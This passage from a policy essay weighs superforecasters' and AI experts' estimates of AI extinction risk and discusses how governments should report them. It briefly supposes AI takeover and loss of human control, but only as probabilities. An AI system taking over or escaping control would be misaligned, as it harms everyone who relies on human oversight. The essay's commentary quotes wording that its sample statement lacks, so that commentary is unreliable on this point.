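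They use Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI, which is higher than either XPT group's figure and covers a broader outcome. Their result depends less on that estimate than it might seem, because the calculation starts from the 0.1-point cut in risk. The level of risk matters mainly because it limits how much a programme can remove.

As a rough check, the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2030 to 2050 imply about a 1.5% chance per decade of losing a tenth of humanity from any cause, and about a 0.15% chance of extinction. The chance of losing 5 billion people must lie between the two. Cutting it by 0.1 percentage points would mean removing between a fifteenth and two-thirds of that risk. But at the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the programme would break even with a cut of only about 0.025 points, or between a sixtieth and a sixth of the risk.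 An official who trusts the superforecasters could still reasonably support the programme.

The argument is weakest on how much the measures would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley offer no detailed evidence for the 0.1 points, but ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours and agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. That fivefold difference is not far short of the eightfold gap between the XPT's groups, and forecasters have studied the programme's effect much less than the risk itself.

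AI accounts for little of the cost. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. Using the first example's method without discounting, $10 billion is worth spending if it removes about one part in 1,300 of the risk of extinction by 2100, based on the superforecasters' estimate, or one part in 10,000, based on the experts'. Both thresholds are low enough that the office could probably approve the money without choosing between the groups.

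Shulman and Thornley advise against basing government policy on the value of future generations. If the loss of everyone who might ever live counts as overwhelmingly bad, a government should make extreme sacrifices to remove even a tiny risk. It might have to cut pensions and medical care, or pay researchers to stay out of risky fields. Shulman and Thornley expect voters to reject this. One objection is that many ordinary moral views also treat the end of humanity as worse than the sum of the deaths. An office that agrees can give extinction extra weight, but it should say how much, because that weight could easily matter more than its choice between 0.38% and 3%.

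### A decision that did depend on the choice

Clancy examined whether speeding up science is a good idea. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it could also enable small groups to engineer deadly pathogens sooner. He used forecasts about engineered pandemics from the XPT's superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts, and considered AI only by adjusting those forecasts for the chance that it would transform the world first. The case therefore shows how a disagreement between superforecasters and experts can affect a decision, but it provides little evidence about whether the AI experts are right.

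When Clancy counted only deaths and ignored extinction, faster science was worthwhile whichever group's forecasts he used. The experts' forecasts implied 18 times as much extra mortality as the superforecasters' (0.0385% a year against 0.0021%), but both were well below the roughly 0.13% at which faster science would stop being worthwhile. In his preferred version of the model, using the superforecasters' figures, a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. Using the experts' figures, it does 48 times as much.

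Once Clancy included extinction, whether faster science did more good than harm depended on whose forecasts he used. The experts' forecasts implied an extinction risk of about 0.023% a year and the superforecasters' about 0.00016%, a 143-fold difference. Clancy measured the value of humanity's long-run future in years of the whole world's present well-being. On the experts' figures, faster science does more harm than good if that future is worth more than about 95 to 472 such years, depending on how he models health. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is about 19,000 to 91,000 years. Someone who values the future at 1,000 years should therefore oppose faster science on the experts' figures and support it on the superforecasters'. At 50 years they should support it on either set of figures, and at a million they should oppose it on either.

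Here, too, the discount rate can determine whether the choice between the two groups changes the decision. By Clancy's formula, a rate of 2% a year makes the future worth about 62 years, so faster science passes under both groups' figures. At 1.1%, the lowest rate in 2023 US federal guidance, the future is worth about 130 years, so in his preferred model faster science fails under the experts' figures but passes under the superforecasters'.

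Clancy gives three reasons for preferring the superforecasters. The first is that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. As with the AI forecasts, though, people who gave high estimates could have scored badly even if those estimates were right.

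His second reason is that some people seem to be pessimistic about everything. The third of participants who were most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01%. Clancy thinks pessimists may be drawn to studying catastrophe, while forecasting tournaments correct people who are too optimistic. The argument is plausible, but these figures are for worried and unworried participants, not for experts and superforecasters, whose median estimates of extinction from natural causes were almost the same.

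The third reason is track records, though Clancy admits the evidence is scant. In one study, superforecasters and academics were about equally good at predicting the effects of development projects, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges. In another, specialists estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their median estimates implied 2.75 attacks in total, and apparently only one happened. But if 2.75 was the right average and the attacks were independent, there would still be about a 24% chance of one or none. The study also had no superforecasters to compare the specialists with.

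Clancy thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are right and a 25% chance that the experts are. Even if the experts are right, he sees a 50% chance that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, in which case slowing down would not help. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the danger by producing defences sooner. He multiplies 25% by 50% and 50% again to get about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. If he were certain that the experts were right, the same calculation would give 25%.

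That change would make him less confident that faster science is good for the world, though he would still think it probably is. He does not weigh how large the loss could be, because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. He advises speeding up science and reducing its dangers through separate policies. His advice to reduce the dangers holds on either group's figures, but his advice to speed up science without worrying much about extinction depends on his preference for the superforecasters.

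### Whether to build transformative AI

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a much larger decision. In their model, a planner who cares only about human welfare must decide whether to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The economy grows by 30% a year if the technology goes well, and everyone dies at once if it goes badly.

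The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In the model, the welfare from consumption C is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ measures aversion to risk. If θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. In the baseline, θ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%, and the planner should go ahead only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%.) The threshold is so low because a future without transformative AI already provides about 99.7% of the welfare that a perfect outcome would bring. Both 0.38% and 3% are above it, so the planner should refuse whichever group is right.

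When θ is 1, welfare has no ceiling and the threshold rises to about 45%, so the planner should build the technology whichever group's figure it uses. When Growiec and Prettner also vary the growth and discount rates, the threshold never falls below 5.5% at θ = 1 and never rises above about 0.3% at θ = 1.5, so the choice of figure doesn't change the decision at either value. With baseline growth and discounting, the threshold falls between the two groups' figures, 0.38% and 3%, only if θ is between about 1.3 and 1.47. The baseline θ is just outside that range, so a small change in it could make the two figures lead to different decisions.

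However, a planner deciding whether to build transformative AI needs the probability of extinction if someone builds it. Neither XPT figure is quite that, because both include the chance that nobody builds it by 2100. Growiec and Prettner illustrate the difference with a scenario called "Nothing Ever Changes", which they match to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The scenario assumes a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 10% chance that it then takes over, and a 19% chance that a takeover ends in disaster, either at once or later. These three numbers are Growiec and Prettner's own guesses, not the superforecasters'. But they show that the risk can be much higher if the technology arrives than it is overall. In this scenario, it is 1.9% if transformative AI arrives and 19% if it takes over.

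The model is too simple to set policy. It assumes that fast growth cannot happen without an AI takeover, and it evaluates the risk of human extinction with a measure of risk aversion estimated from individuals' choices. But it shows that officials who agree on the probability of extinction could still disagree about whether to build the technology, because they value additional wealth differently.

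### What both groups would fund first

In surveys before and after the tournament, the XPT's organisers also asked participants how they would divide resources among the various risks. Hadshar reports three questions, about an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share on all three questions in both surveys, with one exception. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total, but considered AI underfunded at the time. This would explain why they put AI first when adding to existing budgets, even though they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill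 a tenth of humanity.

An office with a fixed amount of new money for work on catastrophic risks could therefore have followed either group's advice in 2022 and started with AI. The answers don't show how large that amount should be, since the questions did not let participants spend the money on schools or hospitals. The answers also depend on how much governments and companies were already spending in 2022, and on whether the money would do any good. As Hadshar points out, if nothing can reduce the risk from AI, the size of that risk should not affect how the office spends its money.

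### Decisions that need the dispute settled

Before choosing between the groups, an office can work out how high the risk would have to be for a measure to pay for itself:

break-even risk = cost / (share removed × number of people × value of a life)

With the values in the first example, a measure that costs $10 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk breaks even if the risk is about 0.03%. Both groups put the risk by 2100 well above that. A measure that has the same effect but costs $2 trillion breaks even at 5.9%, which is above both groups' estimates. If it costs $270 billion, or about 1% of a year's American output, it breaks even at 0.8%. That falls between the two groups' estimates, so the office can't decide on the measure without a view about whom to trust.

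The dispute therefore matters little for research, monitoring, safety testing and other fairly cheap measures, provided they have some real effect. It matters most for measures that impose large costs across the economy for a modest cut in risk, such as a long delay in developing AI. If the office gives the distant future substantial but not overwhelming weight, the dispute can also matter for policies that bring large benefits but add to the risk, as speeding up science might.

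The office may be able to start with the cheap measures and wait for better evidence before making these costly decisions. The experts put extinction risk at 3%, but only 0.02 percentage points of that fall before 2030, by which time many of the questions that divide the groups will have answers. Waiting is still risky, because some measures take years to prepare or work only if governments adopt them early, and the experts who gave the 0.02% figure also underestimated how fast AI would improve.

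## Whether reporting both figures is more honest

An office can approve cheap safety measures without choosing between superforecasters and AI experts, but it still has to tell ministers and the public how large the risk might be. Printing 0.38% and 3% side by side and leaving readers to interpret them seems more candid than reporting only one figure, but most readers will know nothing about where the numbers came from and may draw conclusions that neither group would accept.

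### What official bodies publish

The United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025 and asked it to document where scientists agree and where they don't. Its 40 members published their first findings in July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. They write that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks, which "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They add that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. They give no probability of extinction, whether from superforecasters, domain experts or anyone else.

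The panel's passages on loss of control also leave out the disagreement. A minister who read them would learn that keeping control of AI is an unsolved problem, but not that some well-informed people put the chance of disaster many times higher than others do. According to a disclaimer, the members broadly agree with the document but don't have to endorse every point in it. The disclaimer doesn't identify the points on which they differ.

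The panel was much more willing to use numbers for the economy. It reports forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also gives a median of 1.2% a year by 2030, from a survey that FRI helped to run. The main text describes this figure as AI's contribution to productivity and attributes it to an exercise involving economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. According to a footnote, it is the economists' median forecast for productivity growth as a whole. A reader who skips the footnote could be wrong about both what the number measures and whose forecast it is. An office could easily make the same two mistakes with 0.38% and 3%.

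The panel still has time to decide how to treat extinction, because the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027.

The International AI Safety Report is a separate project that governments began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two are not entirely independent. Its first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), calls the likelihood of extreme failures of control "highly contentious". It adds that expert opinion can offer some guidance while research is scarce, but can't replace research.

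The next version, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), includes human extinction among the outcomes researchers have suggested, and notes that they have described the routes to such a catastrophe only in general terms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes that report's account of how experts differ. Some considered a loss of control within the next several years implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it could be so severe.

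That account is fair, but it is of little use to an official. "Implausible" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. The passage also omits how many experts held each view and what they were expert in, so a reader might assume the three camps were equal in size.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the edition that comes closest to printing both groups' figures. It discusses whether AI could speed up its own development enough to make six years of progress, like that from 2018 to 2024, in two. It reports a median probability of 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, whom it describes as skilled generalists. This is a precedent for an official body that wants to report both, but the passage gives no sample sizes or measure of spread. It also says that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18% if AI systems outperformed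 human researchers on month-long projects, but doesn't make clear whose estimates those were.

Bengio and colleagues go back to using words instead of numbers when they discuss loss of control. They tell policymakers to prepare for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are uncertain, and they list the lack of detailed estimates of that uncertainty as one of the gaps in the evidence.

In the United States, Congress asked for something closer to a forecast. As Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND explain, a 2022 law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The RAND researchers examined AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes and asteroids, and found that the overall risk had been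 rising and would probably keep rising for the next decade.

Both groups in the XPT could accept that the risk is rising, so a finding about its direction doesn't show their disagreement. The law's 30-year period would make the disagreement look larger. The tournament date closest to that period was 2050, 28 years after the forecasts, when the AI experts' median was 37 times the superforecasters'.

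British government publications have also described the risk in words rather than numbers. In *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, a paper for the 2023 summit, the Government Office for Science concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from AI, but that many experts considered the likelihood very low. The government's National Risk Register uses numbers for many emergencies, but its 2023 edition treated AI as a long-term "chronic" risk and gave it no score.

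Scoring AI extinction on the register's scale would not have helped much. The lowest of its five likelihood bands is for events with less than a 0.2% chance, usually assessed over five years. If the XPT's risks were spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the five-year risk would be about 0.19% by the AI experts' estimate and 0.02% by the superforecasters'. Both would fall in the lowest band, so a reader would conclude that the two groups agreed.

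### How intelligence services handle probability and dissent

Intelligence analysts have reported uncertain judgements to busy officials for decades, and they have rules for doing it. The American rules are in *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015). Under these rules, analysts use the scale of seven phrases, explain why they are uncertain and what might change their minds, and state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how good the evidence for that judgement is.

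This distinction is useful for estimates of AI extinction risk. Someone who reads "3%" may think the experts are 97% sure of survival and have good reasons to be. An analyst following the directive would have to add that confidence in the estimate is low, because nobody has data on such events or a tested record of predicting them.

The phrases are less useful, because an analyst would probably call both groups' estimates "remote". The British "probability yardstick" also puts them together, since its "remote chance" covers everything up to 5%. The scales were meant for questions such as whether a government will fall, where the difference between 0.38% and 3% rarely matters.

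The way American intelligence agencies report dissent is a better model. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 requires the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that differences in judgement reach policymakers. In a National Intelligence Estimate, which the agencies write together, an agency that disagrees can include its view and reasons under its own name. The British Joint Intelligence Committee has traditionally preferred to agree on one text.

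The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons shows why it matters to name who holds each view. Most agencies thought that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which had the government's leading centrifuge specialists, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought that the tubes were probably for something else. The secret version named both dissenting agencies, but the public version reported only that most specialists held one view and "some" held the other.

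The public could not have known that "some" included the people who knew most about the subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the omission in 2004, by which time inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The specialists happened to be right, which proves nothing about AI experts, but readers needed to know who disagreed to judge the disagreement.

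### How readers react to disagreement

An official might fear that a public disagreement will damage the office's credibility. Several experiments are relevant to this concern, though none was about AI or extinction.

Smithson (1999), in *Conflict Aversion*, compared how people respond when two equally believable sources contradict each other and when both give the same vague answer covering the same possibilities. For example, one witness might say a car was blue and another that it was green, or both might say it was either blue or green. Across three studies, people generally preferred the vague sources that agreed and judged the conflicting ones less credible.

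The preference was strong when the possible outcome was good, but people divided almost evenly when it was bad. In both cases, they found conflicting sources less credible. Extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be, so readers may not mind hearing about the conflict itself, but they may find both groups less credible because of it.

An office would be wrong to write that "forecasters put the risk between 0.38% and 3%", because neither the superforecasters nor the AI experts collectively gave that range. The wording would probably make the office seem more credible, but it would do so by falsely implying that the two groups agreed on a vague answer.

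Risk professionals also react to disagreement among experts. In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (2007), Laure Cabantous asked 78 French actuaries to price insurance against various losses. They charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was known, and they charged the most when the uncertainty came from experts contradicting one another rather than from an imprecise forecast.

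Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) repeated the comparison with American insurers in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* The insurers priced cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires when experts agreed on one probability, when they agreed on a range, and when they gave different precise probabilities. The insurers again charged more under both kinds of uncertainty than when the experts agreed on one probability. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when the experts disagreed than when the experts agreed on a range, but for house fires they tended to charge less when the experts disagreed.

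For catastrophes, then, officials may act more cautiously when told that estimates conflict than when given a range with the same endpoints. It's hard to call this a mistake, because disagreement between competent people might reasonably suggest that they are all missing something. The insurers also drew different conclusions about the cause of the uncertainty depending on whether it was presented as a conflict or a range. An office that reports a disagreement without explaining it should expect readers to supply their own explanation, perhaps that one of the groups is incompetent.

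The best evidence on trust comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw it with a numerical range, and others with a remark that the true value might be higher or lower.

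People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the drop came from describing the uncertainty in words, while giving a numerical range did little harm. This is evidence against the common assumption that officials must hide uncertainty to keep the public's trust, and against describing uncertainty only in words.

The result may not carry over fully to AI extinction. The participants read about facts that statisticians had measured with a known margin of error, and the range came from a single source. An eightfold disagreement between two groups about something nobody can measure is harder to accept, and Smithson's results suggest that it would damage credibility more. An office that reports both figures should expect to lose some trust, though probably only a modest amount.

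### A standard for honest reporting

An official body can keep the public's trust without deserving it. A good definition of honest reporting is reporting that leaves the reader with no false belief that the body could have prevented.

This standard requires more than accuracy. The joint chiefs of staff were not lying when they told Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion had "a fair chance", but they left him with a belief that one number would have corrected. No office can foresee every misreading or answer them all on one page, so it can be expected to prevent only those that a sensible editor would notice, that a sentence or two would correct, and that might change what a reader does.

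A single figure easily fails this standard. If the office prints only the specialists' 3% or only the superforecasters' 0.38%, readers will assume that the other group gave a similar estimate. A pooled figure of 1% or 2% avoids favouring one group, but readers may assume that the forecasters agreed on it, when it results from the office's own weights.

If a report leaves out all figures and says only that experts disagree, readers may think that nobody has tried to estimate the risk, or that some experts think extinction likely and the rest think it impossible. In the XPT, the typical member of each group thought extinction by 2100 was unlikely, but took it seriously enough to put AI first among the risks needing more money.

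Reporting both figures is more honest than reporting one, in that readers learn that superforecasters and domain experts disagree and roughly by how much. Two numbers may still not be enough.

### What two bare medians leave out

Suppose the office writes, "AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%." The sentence is defensible, but it could leave a reader with several false beliefs.

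Most forecasts fell outside the range between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' median of 3%, although readers shown both figures would most naturally assume that the truth, or at least most opinion, lies between them. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less and half gave 3% or more, so at most about a quarter of them answered between the two medians. Half of the superforecasters gave 0.38% or less. Even if all the other superforecasters gave less than 3%, no more than about 51 of the 117 people who answered were between the medians.

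The sentence also suggests that "AI experts" hold a shared view, although a quarter of them put the risk at 12% or more. It omits the fact that the experts' median is less stable than the superforecasters' because it rests on far fewer answers.

Placing the figures side by side implies that they have equal standing. They may well deserve similar weight, but readers should know that this is the office's judgement, and that it is a difficult one because neither group has a tested record on events of this kind.

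A hurried reader may take 3% for the annual risk, although 3% spread evenly over the 78 years is about 0.04% a year. The present tense in "put the risk at" also suggests that these are current opinions, but they date from 2022. FRI's 2026 survey, which asked different experts, found the two groups much closer on AI catastrophe.

Readers can also misunderstand which outcome the figures refer to. People in the field use "p(doom)" for estimates of both extinction and wider outcomes, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. Someone who has seen such figures in the news will naturally compare them with the office's, unless the office makes clear that its own refer to a narrower outcome.

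Small changes of wording can matter as much as the choice of outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports one of the AI Impacts surveys, used three versions of the question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. One asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause it, another asked how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause it, and a third repeated the first with a limit of 100 years.

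The median answers to the three versions of the question were 5%, 10% and 5%. The second version asked about a failure of control, which is only one way advances in AI could lead to such an outcome. Its median should therefore have been no higher than the first, yet it was twice as high. No one contradicted themselves, since each person answered only one version, but an office that quoted one of these medians without its question could have doubled or halved the apparent risk.

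Finally, the two groups agree on many nearer-term questions about AI, but an official who saw only their widely differing extinction figures would probably expect much less agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2026 that the median expert and the median superforecaster both saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

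### Cherry-picking

Critics may object that reporting both figures lets everyone choose the one that suits them. A company opposed to regulation will quote 0.38%, and a campaign for a pause will quote 3%. A single official estimate would at least give them the same starting point.

This is partly true, but people on both sides can already find whatever number they want. FRI published both medians in 2023, and much more extreme figures are also public. Axios mentions the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99% or higher. If the office printed only one of the XPT's figures, its opponents would soon find the other and could reasonably ask why the office left it out.

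The office can make selective quotation harder by putting both medians in one sentence, with the date and the groups, so that anyone who quotes only one has visibly cut the sentence. If it puts them in separate paragraphs, or one in the summary and the other in an annex, it has already separated them for anyone who wants to quote only one. The Iraq estimate is a warning, because the government's own editors removed the names of the dissenting agencies from the public version.

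Summaries need particular care because many ministers will read nothing else. An office with room for only one sentence might write that the median estimates of AI specialists and superforecasters differed about eightfold in 2022, and that neither group has a tested record on such questions. This omits the absolute size of the risk, but it is less likely to mislead than a single percentage, and it gives readers a reason to read the full statement.

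### Evading judgement

A more serious objection is that publishing both figures lets officials avoid doing their job. Governments pay advisers to weigh evidence, and an adviser who reports only that superforecasters and domain experts give different estimates is accurate but offers little help.

The case for reporting both figures depends on the body's purpose. The UN panel's mandate is to document disagreement and to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so it can reasonably report both figures and explain them. An office that prepares a national risk assessment has to advise on what to do. If it reports both figures without giving its own view, ministers may wrongly think that the evidence supports no conclusion.

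The office can report the disagreement and still make a judgement. It can put the groups' estimates and its own judgement in separate sentences, as American intelligence analysts do with likelihood and confidence. Readers who have no time to study the figures can then use the judgement, and anyone who distrusts it can still consult the estimates.

For many decisions, the office can give its judgement by saying which measures are worthwhile on either estimate, without producing a new probability. If a decision needs a single number, the office can add a pooled figure, present it as its own assumption, and keep both medians beside it.

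### A statement that passes

The following statement, of about 125 words, is meant for the main text of a national risk assessment.

Nobody can calculate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and no group has shown that it can forecast such events. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% among 29 AI specialists and about 0.4% among 88 superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions. The specialists' estimates varied widely, with a quarter at 12% or more and another quarter at 0.25% or less. In 2026, the median estimates for AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 were 5% in a broader expert panel and about 2% among superforecasters. Much of the disagreement is about when AI could become dangerous. We see no good reason to ignore either group. Affordable safety testing is worthwhile even on the lower estimate.

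It opens with the quality of the evidence because readers interpret a number differently once they know that nobody measured it. The opening applies to both groups, so it doesn't favour either.

The second sentence includes most of the information missing from two bare medians, such as the year, the outcome, the date the forecasts run to, and the size of each group. "Middle estimate" is plainer than "median" and makes readers less likely to assume that every specialist said 3%. Few readers will have heard of superforecasters, so the sentence includes a description of who they are and both the strength and the limit of their record.

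The statement rounds 0.38% to 0.4%. The second decimal place would suggest that someone had measured the risk to within a hundredth of a percentage point. The exact medians belong in a note, so that anyone can trace them.

The sentence "These are not limits" directly addresses the most likely misreading, and the quartiles after it show how much the specialists disagreed. A note could add that a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, which is the only quartile available for them.

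The statement includes the 2026 figures because an official reading it now should know that the groups have since given much closer answers to a comparable question. These figures concern catastrophe rather than extinction, so the sentence spells out the outcome. It says "a broader expert panel" so that readers don't take the 5% to mean that the same specialists changed their minds.

FRI's full definition requires the deaths to occur within a five-year period. The statement leaves that out because, in a short sentence, "within five years" would make many readers think the forecast was for 2031, a much worse error than missing a detail of the definition. The note can give the full wording.

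The sentence on timing gives a reason for the disagreement so that readers don't have to guess. It includes "much of" because timing isn't the whole explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its 2026 panellists also disagreed about whether AI could ever kill so many people, and that some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. An office with more space should add this second reason.

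In the last two sentences, the office uses "we" to give its own view. In the first, it tells readers that it has considered whom to trust and has not just listed everyone's opinion. In the second, it bases advice on that judgment, but recommends only measures that don't depend on choosing between the groups. To go further, it would need to defend the weight it gives each group.

Since the standard is about what readers believe, the office can test the statement before publishing it. It could randomly assign people to read either the medians alone or the full text, then ask them whether any expert gave an estimate above 3%, when the forecasts were made, and whether the superforecasters or the experts had a proven record on such questions. If the full text cut the share of people making a given mistake from 50% to 35%, about 170 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.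 The office could then rewrite the sentence behind any mistake that remained common.
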